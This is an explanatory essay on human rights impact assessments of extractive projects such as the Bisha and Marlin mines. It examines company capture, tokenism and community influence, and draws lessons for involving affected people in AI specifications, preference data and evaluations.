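# Involving affected communities in evaluating AI systems: lessons from human rights assessments of mines and oil projects

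## What is a human rights impact assessment, and what has it to do with AI?

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a study of how a project or product affects people's internationally recognised rights, with recommendations for preventing or repairing harm. Most HRIAs done for businesses concern large physical projects such as open-pit mines, oil and gas fields, plantations and factories. The company usually pays outside consultants to carry out the study. The consultants interview workers and neighbours about water, land, wages, security guards and anything else the project affects. Practitioners call these people rights-holders, because the project may affect their rights, to distinguish them from investors, officials and others who only have an interest in the project.

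AI developers have begun to do something that looks similar, inviting members of the public to comment on the rules a model should follow, judge its answers or help test it. For more than twenty years, mining and oil companies have asked outsiders about decisions that the companies then make themselves. Their experience is the closest thing AI developers have to a track record.

### How an assessment proceeds

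*Welcome and Introduction* (Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), the opening part of a manual from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides a human rights impact assessment into five phases, all of which involve contact with rights-holders.

The first phase is scoping. The team reads up on the country and the project, decides which sites, suppliers and groups to cover, and draws up the terms of reference, which set the study's questions, scope, budget and timetable. Most of this is desk work. At the Bisha mine in Eritrea, the consultants prepared the terms of reference in June and July 2013, after the company's commission and the meetings that followed, and made their first field trip in October. People living near a mine may therefore first encounter the study after its questions have been written. The manual's earlier edition, *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox*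 (2016), by Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues, includes a practitioners' checklist with an item on whether rights-holders took part in developing the terms of reference.

The team then establishes a baseline, a description of how far people actually enjoy their rights at a given moment. Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Phase 2*, warn against treating it as a neutral starting point. The project is judged against international human rights standards, so it does not pass merely because it leaves a bad situation no worse. Much of the material comes from fieldwork, through interviews, focus groups of six to twelve people, and maps that residents draw of the places they use. Women's groups often mark different things on these maps from men's groups, including water sources and areas where violence is common, so the findings depend on whom the team asks.

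The team then ranks the harms by severity, which depends on how grave each harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can put it right. The team does not consider probability at this stage. For example, a dam holding mine waste may be very unlikely to fail but would bury a village if it did. Ranking by severity puts the dam first, although multiplying harm by likelihood might place it below dust from a road. The ranking decides only the order in which the company acts. The company is responsible for addressing every harm on the list, and it may not offset a poisoned river with jobs or a new school. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Phase 3* (2020) adds that assessors must establish severity in dialogue with the people who bear the harm.

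The next step is a plan of recommendations that sets out who in the company will do what and by when. Reporting and follow-up come after that. At Bisha, the consultants returned for two more field missions after their 2014 report and published an audit in 2015.

Nestlé and the Danish Institute carried out eleven assessments together between 2010 and 2015. Götzmann and colleagues report that a typical one took six or seven months, during which the team spent two to three weeks in the country and held 70 to 80 interviews with managers, suppliers, UN agencies and academics as well as workers and residents. "Consulting the community" can therefore mean only about two weeks on the ground, though some teams spend much longer in the field. Field visits for the assessment of the Marlin gold mine in Guatemala came to more than 180 days.

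### How it differs from environmental and social assessment

Companies were already producing environmental and social impact assessments when HRIAs appeared, and HRIAs took most of their steps from them. One difference, described by Kemp and Vanclay (2013) in *Human rights and impact assessment*, is that social assessments start with issues nominated by everyone concerned, including affected communities, whereas HRIAs start with internationally recognised rights. A fixed list makes it harder for a company to leave out awkward subjects such as the conduct of its security guards. But it also makes participation harder, because the agenda is set outside the community, in legal language that Kemp and Vanclay think calls for specialists.

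A social assessment also weighs benefits alongside harms, while an HRIA concentrates on harms. The legal difference may matter most in practice. Most countries require environmental assessments by law, and the public can usually read and comment on them. In the 2016 teaching note *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, Wielga knew of no country that required an HRIA by law and reported that many companies kept theirs entirely confidential. Laws on corporate due diligence have spread since then, so the point about legal requirements is dated. But in 2019, the University of Queensland's *First public human rights report into PNG gas industry* still described such assessments in Papua New Guinea as voluntary and generally confidential.

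### From Tangguh to the Guiding Principles

In 2002 BP hired Bennett Freeman, a former US State Department official, to study the human rights consequences of Tangguh, a gas project it was planning in West Papua, Indonesia. BP expected trouble there over the role of the Indonesian military, as the campaign group Down to Earth reported in *BP and Tangguh test*. Reuters Events counts the resulting study among the first human rights impact assessments in the world. BP announced findings in 2003 and took its final investment decision in March 2005, according to Down to Earth's *Human rights* pages. Some 300 organisations and individuals complained to BP's chief executive that the project was failing its human rights commitments, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre documents in *Tangguh gas project, West Papua*. In 2005 the UN appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, to clarify companies'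 human rights responsibilities. Ruggie (2007), in *Report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General*, noted that the public had seen only one such assessment, Tangguh's, and only in summary. An earlier UN draft, which would have given companies the same range of duties as states, had split governments, business and campaigners. Ruggie instead proposed that states protect rights, companies respect them and both provide remedies. The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed his Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011.

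Under Principle 18, companies assessing their effects on rights should undertake "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups". The official United Nations text does not define "meaningful". According to its commentary, consultation should enable companies to assess their impacts accurately, and companies should consult people directly, taking account of language and other barriers. Where that is impossible, they may turn to independent experts instead. Under Principle 19, companies should then act on what they find. Neither principle gives the people consulted a vote, a veto or a right to a reasoned reply. A company could therefore follow Principle 18 sincerely while treating residents only as a source of information. Götzmann's 2017 article, *Human Rights Impact Assessment of Business Activities*, likewise concludes that the whole procedure is a management tool designed for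 companies, and that rights-holders have to fit into it.

### Who runs the study, and who can refuse the project

The Principles do not prescribe who should run the assessment, and three forms have emerged. In a company-commissioned assessment, the company under study pays consultants to do the work and sets the scope. This is the usual form, partly because few companies employ people with the expertise. Wielga, who directs a think tank that carries out assessments, calls bias "a fundamental and critical problem" in this form. The method is unsettled and relies heavily on judgement, so consultants who depend on company fees can favour the company without falsifying anything.

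In a community-based assessment, affected people and the organisations that support them choose the questions and lead the fieldwork instead. These studies are often public, which is an advantage, but Wielga notes that companies have frequently dismissed them as baseless attacks. Company-led and community-led studies can both be accused of bias, but the effect is unequal because the company still decides what happens to the mine. In a joint assessment, the company and representatives of the affected people govern the study together, which should make it harder for either side to disown the result. This raises the questions of who picked the representatives and whether they can match the company's lawyers and engineers.

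Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the principle that Indigenous peoples may approve or refuse a project on their lands before it begins, with full information and without pressure. It draws on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and a convention of the International Labour Organization. Kemp and Vanclay observe that it is not part of the minimum standard in the Guiding Principles, but it appears in the 2012 standards of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, and through them in the rules of many commercial banks. Companies, governments and communities still dispute whether consent amounts to a veto, who may give it on a people's behalf, and whether anyone other than Indigenous peoples can claim it. Because the principle grew out of particular peoples' claims to particular lands, extending it to the users of a software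 product would need a separate justification.

### Telling influence from its imitations

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on public involvement in its urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. The lowest two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, in which officials try to educate or "cure" the people they meet. She grouped the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because people may be informed and give their views but cannot make anyone heed them. Citizens share in the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Principle 18 requires consultation, which is the fourth rung.

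The ladder sorts arrangements by how much power officials hand over, but it is less useful for finding out what resulted. Villagers with no seat on any committee may still stop a road by blocking it, while a committee with a community majority may find that nothing important reaches its agenda. Judging a particular case therefore means looking at particular decisions, mainly by applying three tests.

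Capture occurs when the party being assessed controls an assessment's questions, staff or conclusions. One can test for it by finding out who could have stopped an unwelcome finding, including who wrote the terms of reference and who could dismiss the assessors, edit the draft or withhold the report. Company funding creates the opportunity for capture but does not prove it, because a contract can give all of those powers to someone else.

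Tokenism, in a narrower sense than Arnstein's, is consultation that has no way of changing the decision. The evidence for it is mostly in dates and procedures, which show whether the decision was still open when people spoke and whether anyone with authority over it had to receive and answer what they said. Götzmann cites findings that consultation often comes after the critical decisions, and that communities end up responding to information the company has chosen to give them. An unchanged decision does not prove tokenism by itself, because people may have had every chance to object and been content with the plan.

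A community has real influence when its participation changes a decision. This is the hardest test to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence is a dated plan from before the participation, an altered plan from after it, a record connecting the two, and the absence of a better explanation, such as a court order, a lender's condition or a fall in the price of copper. The size of the change also matters. Residents who get a truck route moved and residents who get a pit cancelled have both had influence, but cancelling the pit averts far more harm.

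### Where values enter an AI system

The developer of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, makes choices about values in at least three places. One such chatbot might answer people's questions about welfare benefits.

The first place is the model specification, sometimes called a constitution, which describes how the developer wants the model to behave. It might determine whether the chatbot should advise a claimant directly or send her to a lawyer, and what it should do if she admits to misreporting her income. Developers use the specification to produce training examples and to grade the model's answers, so one sentence in it can affect a very large number of conversations.

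Developers also use preference data, which records people's judgments of which model answers are better. Usually, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The developer trains a second model to predict these picks, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The choice of raters, the instructions they follow and the way the developer combines their disagreements all affect which values the chatbot reflects. If seven out of ten raters like a brisk, confident answer, but the only three who have claimed disability benefit find it misleading, a simple majority vote will favour the answer despite their objection.

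The third is evaluations, the tests a developer runs before and after release. Someone decides which harms to test for, writes the rubric (the criteria for scoring a model's output) and sets the pass mark. If nobody tests the chatbot's answers about disability benefit, mistakes in those answers will not affect whether it passes.

Human rights practitioners already think their method can be applied to AI. In *Phase 3* of a separate guide for digital activities, Kernell and Veiberg (2020) adapted the Danish Institute's general manual. Kernell's *Guidance on human rights impact assessment of digital activities* (2020) offers the adapted method to any company that designs, sells or uses digital products. Adapting the steps does not show whether consultation would work any better than it has at mines.

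Assessing a mine and evaluating an AI system can be compared because power is distributed similarly in both. A mining company and an AI developer each hold most of the technical information, pay for the inquiry, choose whom to ask and make the decision afterwards, while some of the people who bear the consequences never agreed to the project or product. These conditions make capture and tokenism easy. A rater choosing between two answers the developer supplied is also in much the position Götzmann describes, reacting to material somebody else selected. However, a mine has neighbours whom an assessor can find and who can block the gate if necessary, whereas the people a chatbot affects are scattered and mostly unknown to one another. Late consultation is also less likely to be useless for AI, because a developer can revise a specification or retrain a model, while a mined mountain cannot be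 restored.

In 2017, Götzmann knew of no empirical study that had systematically evaluated whether assessments of individual projects work. Because so many reports are confidential, the known mining cases tend to be ones that a company chose to publish or that somebody fought over. They can show how consultation fails and what was in place when it succeeded, but not how often it succeeds. The question for AI is whether the people a system affects can shape its specification, preference data and evaluations, and which arrangements already tried at mines would enable them to do so.

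## How do companies come to control the assessments made of them?

A mining company can control a study of its own conduct even if no one intends to deceive. The company writes the brief, chooses among the bidders, comments on the draft and files the report, much as it would when buying a geological survey.

Bainton and Kung (2026), in *The commercial determinants of social impact assessment in the global mining industry*, studied social impact assessments as services that mining companies buy from consultants, rather than as research. They first read 30 published reports, all in English, for background. They then interviewed about 45 experienced practitioners, roughly four-fifths of whom were consultants or handled social issues inside mining companies. In 2023 they presented their interim results to a workshop of about 20 people at the annual conference of the International Association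 for Impact Assessment. Companies usually buy HRIAs from consultants in the same way.

### Buying an assessment, stage by stage

When a company commissions an assessment, it writes the terms of reference. Interviewees said that these tend to be generic when the company mainly wants a permit, because having the document then matters more than its contents. One of them said that once a company has its licence, the social impact assessment goes "on the top shelf". At a working mine, a community relations officer below manager rank often writes the terms. This officer has little training in social science and spends most days dealing with disputes. Interviewees said it was common to copy the terms from an earlier study, which saves time.

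Companies often set the budget for an assessment before they decide its scope. The budget may simply be what a similar study cost, or money that a department will lose if it doesn't spend it. The mine's general manager usually approves both the budget and the scope. Managers who had experienced an outburst of community anger were reportedly more willing to pay for a thorough study, which led Bainton and Kung to observe that harm to communities becomes a precondition for better practice.

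A community's concerns can be left out at this stage without anyone deciding to ignore them. Suppose women near a planned mine are worried about a camp for several hundred male workers, but the officer has copied the terms of reference from a mine whose workers lived in town. Nobody will have budgeted for talking to the women about the camp.

Consultants bid for the work. Firms earn nothing for writing bids, so the large ones often leave the job to junior staff, who work from old proposals. One consultant remembered copying most of a bid from a document that a senior colleague had called "approved text". Clients often don't disclose their budget, so bidders guess the winning price and design a study to fit it. The easiest ways to lower the price are to underestimate the time needed, send the most junior people who can do the job and replace long interviews with a quick survey.

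Companies that cannot judge the quality of a bid may choose a firm by its reputation, even if that reputation is for engineering, or pick a supplier already in their procurement system. Interviewees also said that companies had blacklisted some very experienced practitioners for being too critical. Other consultants would take note even if companies did this rarely.

Some of the pressure comes from the consultants' own employers. One interviewee had wanted to argue for better methods until the head of the firm, without any request from a mining company, sent an email telling them to just do their job. The interviewee, whose family were immigrants, dropped the matter because losing the job might have forced the family to leave the country.

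In the third stage, implementation, the consultants go into the field. The senior people whose names helped win the contract are usually too expensive to spend weeks there, so junior consultants and locally hired interviewers do much of the work. The company may put some places or people off limits for security or political reasons, or restrict fieldwork to daylight hours, and these rules affect who gets interviewed. Of the 30 reports that Bainton and Kung read, only two mentioned an ethical framework for the research.

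The draft then goes to the company for comment. Consultants said they sometimes toned down a finding so that the client would accept it, or left out something that might lose them the next contract. Company managers also "soften the language". Recommendations are especially sensitive because a bank can turn them into conditions on a loan. One industry insider called them "nooses around the company".

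Finally, the company decides what to do with the report. A few companies have refused delivery or suppressed the findings. More often the report goes unused, because the team that ordered it for the permit has moved on and the managers at the mine have no time to read its several hundred pages. Reports are also hard to use because they rarely include data that engineers can put on a map, such as the locations of houses, schools and clinics, which they would need to plan an evacuation from below a dam of mine waste.

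Government regulators normally don't see an assessment until this last stage. By then the company and the consultants have decided between themselves what to ask, whom to interview and how to word the report. A regulator can send the report back, but it can't learn from it what people who weren't interviewed would have said.

### Why the pattern persists

Bainton and Kung describe three feedback loops that keep the arrangement in place. In the first, a poor study gives mine staff little to show for the money, so they find it harder to argue for a better one next time. In the second, companies need consultants for expertise and legitimacy and consultants need companies for contracts, so neither gains much by upsetting the other. In the third, many regulators have few social scientists and are under political pressure to approve projects, so they let weak reports through. Companies and consultants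 then have little reason to produce stronger reports, and regulators who rely on the industry's information become less able to recognize weak ones.

Only part of this is capture in the strict sense. A hurried survey by a beginner is bad research, but it could exaggerate a harm as easily as miss one. Selection pushes the errors in the company's favour when critical consultants lose work, some residents are off limits, and the passages people edit are the alarming ones. Poor research also helps the company indirectly, because thin evidence is easier to dismiss.

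Most human rights impact assessments are voluntary, so fewer of them are done merely to satisfy a permit office, and practitioners thought that studies prompted by a real question got more use. But a voluntary study may have no regulator to read it, even when it is finished.

An AI developer that hires a research firm to study how disabled people fare with its chatbot would be buying an assessment much as mining and oil companies do, and the firm would presumably want to be hired again. Only evidence about AI developers can show whether they come to control such assessments as a result.

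### How far the practitioners' evidence goes

People have little reason to make up compromises of their own, and Bainton and Kung heard similar accounts from both sides of the contract and from several continents. The two researchers say that frustration with their own work as practitioners partly motivated the study. They also disclose that the mining company Rio Tinto provided seed money through a partnership with the University of Queensland. The study seems to be a small example of company funding that did not produce findings favourable to the funder.

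The larger difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. The research covered assessments that companies commission and consultants carry out, so it cannot show that a study commissioned by a ministry or a village council would be less rushed or less cautious. A consultant working for a ministry may also bid low and hope for more work. The interviews also cannot show how common each practice is. People tend to remember striking cases, and a few stories about blacklisting do not establish whether it is routine or rare. All the interviewees were practitioners, so the research lacks accounts from the residents who were surveyed.

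The study is therefore good evidence of how a company can come to control an assessment, but weak evidence of how often this happens or whether different funding would prevent it. Bainton and Kung argue that better scoping, ethics rules and stronger regulators are necessary but insufficient, and that the commercial model itself must be abandoned. But their own interviews give some reason to think that the model makes good work difficult rather than impossible. Practitioners reported that studies done under it were better used when a manager had a specific question to answer or had learned from an earlier conflict.

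### The Bisha mine in Eritrea

Outsiders can rarely check a company-commissioned assessment against evidence that others gathered separately. One exception is Bisha, a gold, copper and zinc mine in Eritrea, about 150 kilometres west of the capital, Asmara. At the time of the assessments, Nevsun Resources of Vancouver owned 60 per cent of the mine and the state mining corporation, ENAMCO, owned the rest.

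Eritrean law requires 18 months of national service, but the government has kept many conscripts for years and sent some of them to work for companies that the state or the ruling party owns. One of these companies, Segen Construction, built roads and staff housing at Bisha. Nevsun told Human Rights Watch that the government had insisted on Segen, and that Nevsun had not looked into Segen's human rights record before hiring it (*Hear No Evil*, 2013).

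Human Rights Watch interviewed four people who had worked at the Bisha mine during its construction between 2008 and 2011. Two said they had been conscripts. They described 12-hour days and poor food, and one said he had spent four months in prison for leaving without permission to attend a grandparent's funeral. Another former worker recalled superiors telling conscripts not to give "the white man" any information. Nevsun had asked its contractor, Segen, for permission to interview Segen's workers privately and inspect their camp. Segen refused both requests, and Nevsun decided not to go against its wishes. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that so few interviews were not conclusive proof.

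In February 2013 Human Rights Watch testified about Bisha before a subcommittee of the Canadian parliament. Later that year Nevsun, with ENAMCO's cooperation, commissioned the *Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Bisha Mine in Eritrea* (2014) from LKL International Consulting, a consultancy run by Lloyd Lipsett. The consultants visited Eritrea twice, for nine and ten days, and formally interviewed 44 people on the first visit and 36 on the second. The interviewees included managers, officials and business partners as well as workers and traditional leaders, so fewer than 80 were rights-holders. Some people spoke in groups, but most spoke in private.

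The consultants got further than Nevsun had. They talked to Segen's workers at the mine and in the camp, who said they had completed their national service. They also spot-checked Segen's files in Asmara and found the discharge papers. LKL International Consulting reported that Bisha's own employees were working there voluntarily and that the mine had procedures for keeping conscripts out. The consultants chose not to "confirm or deny past allegations" and instead recommended better complaint procedures so that people could raise past or present grievances.

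Nevsun accepted all the recommendations. After outside organisations suggested that the assessors follow up, Nevsun and ENAMCO commissioned the same firm, LKL International Consulting, to do so. For the audit, *Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Bisha Mine in Eritrea* (2015), the consultants interviewed 107 people, individually or in groups, during two week-long visits in January and May 2015. Over all four visits, they spent about 33 days in the country, much less time than the Marlin assessors spent in the field.

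LKL International Consulting reported that the government had assigned it no minders, that no supervisors or managers had sat in on interviews, and that it had found no national service workers at Bisha. The inspections of the Segen camp seem to have been less private. The chair of the Canadian subcommittee and Canada's ambassador took part in the one in January, and the mine's head of human resources took part in the one in May. The consultants say that the two Canadians stayed out of confidential interviews. Even so, a worker who saw the assessor arrive with the mine's head of human resources might well have wondered who else would learn what he said.

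### The UN inquiry and the replies

In June 2015, two months before LKL released its audit, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Human Rights in Eritrea came to a very different conclusion. Its *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* draws on 550 confidential interviews with witnesses in other countries, because the commission could not visit Eritrea. The commission collected evidence of forced labour in the "development and exploitation" of the Bisha mine. The campaign group MiningWatch Canada notes that the passages on Bisha include reports of beatings and torture.

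Nevsun's chief executive, Cliff Davis, called the UN report "sensational" and "unbelievable", according to Mining Weekly's *Internal audit under way at Nevsun as report alleges forced Eritrean labour*. He objected that the commission had never visited the mine, had turned down Nevsun's attempts to engage with it and had ignored the company's assessment. The first objection is weak because the commission could not enter Eritrea. The other two are stronger, since LKL had sent the commission the assessment in January, and the commission could have talked to the company to check which years the allegations covered and what screening was in place at the time.

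Lipsett and Todd Romaine, Nevsun's vice-president for corporate social responsibility, explained their work at a London meeting that month, according to Chatham House's *Business and Human Rights in Eritrea* (2015). Lipsett said it was unusual for a company of Nevsun's size to commission such an assessment voluntarily. Romaine said that the company made spot checks and could lose its mining licence if anyone found conscripts in its operations. He also said he had never seen human rights abuses on his travels in Eritrea. That is weak evidence about forced labour, because a visitor cannot see whether workers are free to leave.

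### Was the assessment right about the years it studied?

The two sets of findings may describe different years. The conscripts who spoke to Human Rights Watch had worked at Bisha during construction, while LKL International Consulting began its fieldwork in October 2013. In an email to Nevsun that LKL quotes, the chair of the UN inquiry wrote that its report focused on the building of the mine up to the start of production. Nevsun told Human Rights Watch that Segen's workforce at the mine peaked at about 440 in 2010, but LKL found 40 Segen workers there in January 2015 and 60 in May. The mine had also begun screening workers for national service in 2009 and had since tightened the procedure. There may well have been few conscripts left, or none, by the time the consultants came.

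But the evidence is too weak to show that the assessment was right even about its own period. The assessment relied heavily on discharge papers and on what workers said inside Eritrea, where Human Rights Watch thought independent human rights work would put interviewers and interviewees at risk of reprisals. The UN inquiry had raised the possibility that discharge papers were forged and workers intimidated. LKL acknowledged this and recommended further audits. A conscript with false papers who was afraid to talk would have looked much the same to the assessor as a free employee. The consultants also took rising staff turnover as a sign that people could quit, which is reasonable for the mine's direct employees but is weak evidence about Segen's.

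In 2014 LKL declined to judge the allegations about past practices. In its 2015 audit it went further, stating that it had consistently asked workers and managers about those practices and that nobody had offered anything to corroborate the claims. The people it asked were still in Eritrea, many still worked for the mine or a contractor, and most of Segen's construction workforce had left.

Dividing the history into construction and production also leaves out construction that took place after production began. In early 2012, a year into production, Nevsun started building for the mine's copper phase with its own staff. Human Rights Watch reported that the government ordered it to stop and that Segen came back, with an estimated peak of 130 workers. This was more than a year before LKL's first visit. The UN commission's phrase "development and exploitation" also leaves open whether forced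 labour continued after 2011. The assessments show only that the consultants saw no sign of conscripts between 2013 and 2015, using methods that could have missed them. The consultants did not investigate the years with the most serious allegations.

Whether this amounts to capture depends on how past events came to be left out. Nevsun chose and paid the consultants, LKL, and hired them again after a report whose recommendations it readily accepted. LKL then audited how well Nevsun had carried out LKL's own advice. But Nevsun published the assessment, and Lipsett answered questions about it before the Canadian parliamentary subcommittee. Neither report contains any sign that the company ruled a subject out. LKL said it left out past events because they are hard to establish, and because the UN inquiry and a lawsuit already gave individuals somewhere to take their cases.

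Still, the consultants' lists of interviewees include no former workers who had fled Eritrea. Human Rights Watch had found four people who had worked at Bisha, and the UN inquiry heard hundreds of witnesses abroad, so it was possible to find some. Former conscripts in exile were the people most likely to contradict the company and the most able to do so safely. A study meant to improve how a working mine is managed could easily leave them out without anyone at Nevsun asking, and the company would still benefit.

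In November 2014 three former workers, Gize Yebeyo Araya, Kesete Tekle Fshazion and Mihretab Yemane Tekle, sued Nevsun in British Columbia, alleging slavery, forced labour and torture during the mine's construction (Amnesty International Canada, *Amnesty International applauds settlement in landmark Nevsun Resources mining case*). Nevsun denied the allegations and argued that a Canadian court could not judge the acts of a foreign government (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Nevsun lawsuit (re Bisha mine, Eritrea)*). In February 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada allowed the case to go ahead. That October the two sides settled on confidential terms, for a sum that Amnesty International described as "significant" (Brend, 2020, *Landmark settlement is a message to Canadian companies extracting resources overseas*, CBC). Because the case never came to trial, no court has ruled on whether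 conscripts built the mine.

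## Why does consultation so often change nothing?

At Bisha, Nevsun chose its own assessors, who never heard from the exiles most likely to contradict the company. Goldcorp, another Vancouver company, gave up much more control over the assessment of its Marlin gold and silver mine in Guatemala. It could not edit the report, and the consultants, including Lloyd Lipsett, who later assessed Bisha, often criticized the company harshly. Yet the people living around Marlin had little say in what the consultants recommended or how Goldcorp responded.

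The mine lay across two municipalities in the western highlands. San Miguel Ixtahuacán is home to Mam Maya, and Sipacapa to the Sipakapense, a distinct Maya people. Glamis Gold got the permits in 2003 and began mining in 2005. Goldcorp merged with Glamis in late 2006 and ran Marlin through a local subsidiary, Montana Exploradora, until the mine closed in 2017. People had already died in the dispute by the time Goldcorp arrived. In January 2005 soldiers and police fired on people who were blocking equipment bound for the mine, killing Raul Castro Bocel, according to *Case Study: Goldcorp Inc.'s Marlin mine* by the CNCA, a Canadian network that campaigns for corporate accountability.

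### A study that investors asked for

Shareholders demanded the assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine. A group of them toured the mine in February 2008, met residents, officials, campaigners and managers, and then submitted a resolution asking for a formal study (Legal Cultures of the Subsoil, *2008 Goldcorp Shareholder Tour of Marlin Mine leads to Shareholder Resolution*). The investors included two Swedish national pension funds and the staff pension fund of a Canadian union. In March 2008 they and Goldcorp signed a memorandum setting the terms of the assessment, which *Human Rights Assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine* (On Common Ground Consultants, 2010) describes in detail.

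Goldcorp would pay for the assessment, and a three-member steering committee would run it, with one member each representing Goldcorp, the shareholders and Guatemalan civil society. The committee set the scope and timetable and chose the consultants. Neither the Mam nor the Sipakapense communities had a seat of their own. The arrangement resembled a joint assessment, but with investors on the committee instead of the affected people.

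The memorandum did limit the company's control over the study in several ways. Goldcorp and Montana had no say over the report's content, form or findings. The committee could keep factual information confidential, but it did so only once, and the consultants said this did not affect their findings. After comments from the consultants and the peer reviewer, the terms also made clear that the study's purpose was to improve the company's respect for human rights, not its ability to operate profitably. These safeguards protected what the consultants wrote, but gave residents no control over whether there should be a study or what would happen at the mine in the meantime.

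### How the study shrank

When the consultants started in October 2008, they wanted a local organisation as a partner and community representatives to help design and oversee the work. International Alert, a peacebuilding organisation in London, was to review it. The team spent more than 180 days in Guatemala, including over 80 in the two municipalities, where it spent much of its time trying to agree with local groups on how the study should work.

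The consultants could not get the communities' agreement to the assessment. Guatemala was debating a new mining law, and people treated the assessment as a stand-in for the argument about mining. Meetings where community authorities were to decide whether to take part increasingly ended in conflict and threats of violence. The consultants concluded that the assessment was adding to the tension and might endanger participants.

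In May 2009 the steering committee accepted that the original design was not feasible. The team would instead mainly review Montana's policies and practices, using documents, experts and as much local participation as it could get. It dropped the word "impact" from the title because it could no longer claim to have fully identified the mine's impacts. The committee also cancelled the planned peer review after consulting International Alert and concluding that it was no longer possible.

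The consultants then asked local leaders in San Miguel to find people with a wide range of views. Between November 2008 and June 2009 they held 189 individual interviews, nine group interviews with 84 people, ten focus groups with 95 people and eight informal discussions. They had no comparable helpers in Sipacapa. Only 35 of the 213 local people they counted lived there, and about ten of those 35 worked for the mine. The organisations most opposed to the mine turned down their invitations.

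On Common Ground Consultants stated that the views of the Sipakapense people and of critical local organisations "cannot be considered to have been included fully". The consultants thought this gap most weakened their findings on prior consultation and land purchases. Much of the public criticism of the original consultation had come from Sipacapa's leaders, so this was the subject on which the study most needed their views.

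The sample leaned towards people with ties to the mine. Current and former workers, contractors and participants in the company foundation's programmes made up about two-fifths of the nearly 350 people the team spoke to. Only three local people in legal proceedings with Montana took part. The groups demanding closure had stayed away and encouraged others to do the same, so the consultants' observation that few interviewees wanted the mine to close is weak evidence of local opinion.

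### What the consultants recommended and what Goldcorp did

Even with this sample, the consultants found that Montana had failed to respect Indigenous peoples' rights in its consultations and land purchases, had infringed workers' right to organise, and had set aside too little money to close the mine safely. Their most drastic recommendation was to halt all land purchases, exploration and expansion until the state took an effective part in consulting the communities and the communities had agreed how any future purchases would work. They also recommended that Montana repair or pay for cracked houses, post a bond for closure, and prepare a backup water supply for households that relied on a spring below the mine's waste dam.

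Residents supplied evidence for these recommendations, but the consultants drew them up largely from their own judgement and examples of good practice. The consultants acknowledged that they had not consulted the affected people about the recommendations, and told Goldcorp to do so before acting, except where action was urgent.

Goldcorp's own account, *Marlin*, is mostly about reporting and management. The company published a response on 30 June 2010 that explained how people could comment, then issued updates in October 2010, April 2011 and June 2017. It says it adopted all the recommendations on communicating its progress, a much narrower claim than adopting every recommendation. In 2014 it introduced a management system that brought human rights into its business processes, which it describes as a key recommendation of the assessment.

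CNCA gives a less favourable account, saying that Goldcorp did not carry out the recommended halt to land purchases, exploration and expansion. It also cites civil society groups who counted only 24 of 42 recommendations for mine closure as completed when Marlin shut in 2017. It is unclear which 42 they meant, because the assessment contains about 80 recommendations and only a handful concern closure. CNCA says it has not independently verified the allegations in the reports it cites.

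The two accounts could both be true, since Goldcorp could have reported on time, rewritten its policies and still rejected the measure that would have restricted its business most. The share of recommendations completed is therefore a poor measure of influence. It counts a new reporting procedure the same as a halt to expansion, though only the halt would have protected land that people had not yet sold.

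### Was it reasonable to refuse?

Before the fieldwork began, critics had complained that nobody had consulted the communities and that mining would continue during the study. In a statement posted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Goldcorp Inc's Pre-determined Human Rights Impact Assessment to proceed in Guatemala*, they said they expected the consultants' work to "legitimize" the mine while doing little to change the treatment of people who criticised mining.

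They were wrong to call the result predetermined, at least if they meant that the consultants would clear the company. Their worry about legitimacy was better founded. Goldcorp later described the assessment as guided by "transparency, independence and inclusivity", and that description did not mention that the Sipakapense were largely missing. If Sipakapense leaders had taken part, the company could have made the same claim with more justification, and the Sipakapense would have gained no power over the mine.

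Some of the mine's opponents used other procedures instead. In December 2009 four organisations in San Miguel, including the Catholic parish, filed a complaint through their coalition, FREDEMI, with the Canadian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies (*Specific Instance Complaint*, 2009). The office offered dialogue, although according to CNCA the complainants had asked for an independent investigation and said they did not want dialogue, because trust had broken down.

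Another petition, which 13 communities had filed in 2007, got further. On 20 May 2010, three days after Goldcorp's assessment came out, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Guatemala to suspend the mine. The International Labour Organization had recommended suspension that February, according to MiningWatch Canada. The government declined, saying its own review had found no grounds for suspension, and the commission withdrew its request in December 2011. These routes did not stop the mine either, but they involved bodies that were willing to call for its suspension. The steering committee, by contrast, had commissioned a study of how Montana could respect human rights while it went on mining.

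Refusal still had drawbacks. Without more evidence from Sipacapa, the consultants could say little about effects on Sipakapense culture and land, and they warned against assuming that findings about the Mam also applied to the Sipakapense. Someone with a cracked house might also have gained more from a documented complaint than from a boycott, and some people in San Miguel wanted the study to go ahead.

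On balance, refusing to take part was reasonable for organisations that wanted the mine closed, since the study could not close the mine and their participation would have made the study look more representative. Their case for persuading others to stay away is weaker, because a resident who wanted compensation or cleaner water rather than closure might have accepted the risk of lending the study some credibility.

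### People heard too late, and heard too little

Consultation can be useless for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. People may be too afraid to speak however early a meeting is held, and those in charge may ignore them even if the translation is good. Marlin's original consultation, in 2003, is an example of the harm done by bad timing and poor information.

The government needed an environmental and social impact assessment before it could approve the mine. Interviews and company documents suggest that consultation on the assessment began in June 2003, the month Montana submitted it. Nothing residents said after that could change the assessment, or the design and safeguards described in it. In September Montana asked the authorities of both municipalities for signed letters of support and received them. The environment ministry approved the assessment that month, and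 the mining ministry granted the licence in November. Montana delivered copies of the full assessment to the two municipalities in February 2004, although the company said the document had already been available in its local offices.

The environment ministry made the study available for 20 days in Guatemala City and the departmental capital. According to government records, one person or group looked at it and nobody commented formally. The mining ministry then allowed 30 days for objections and recorded none. This doesn't show that nobody minded, because the full study was a long technical document, and people in the villages may not have known what was in it or that they had to object by a deadline.

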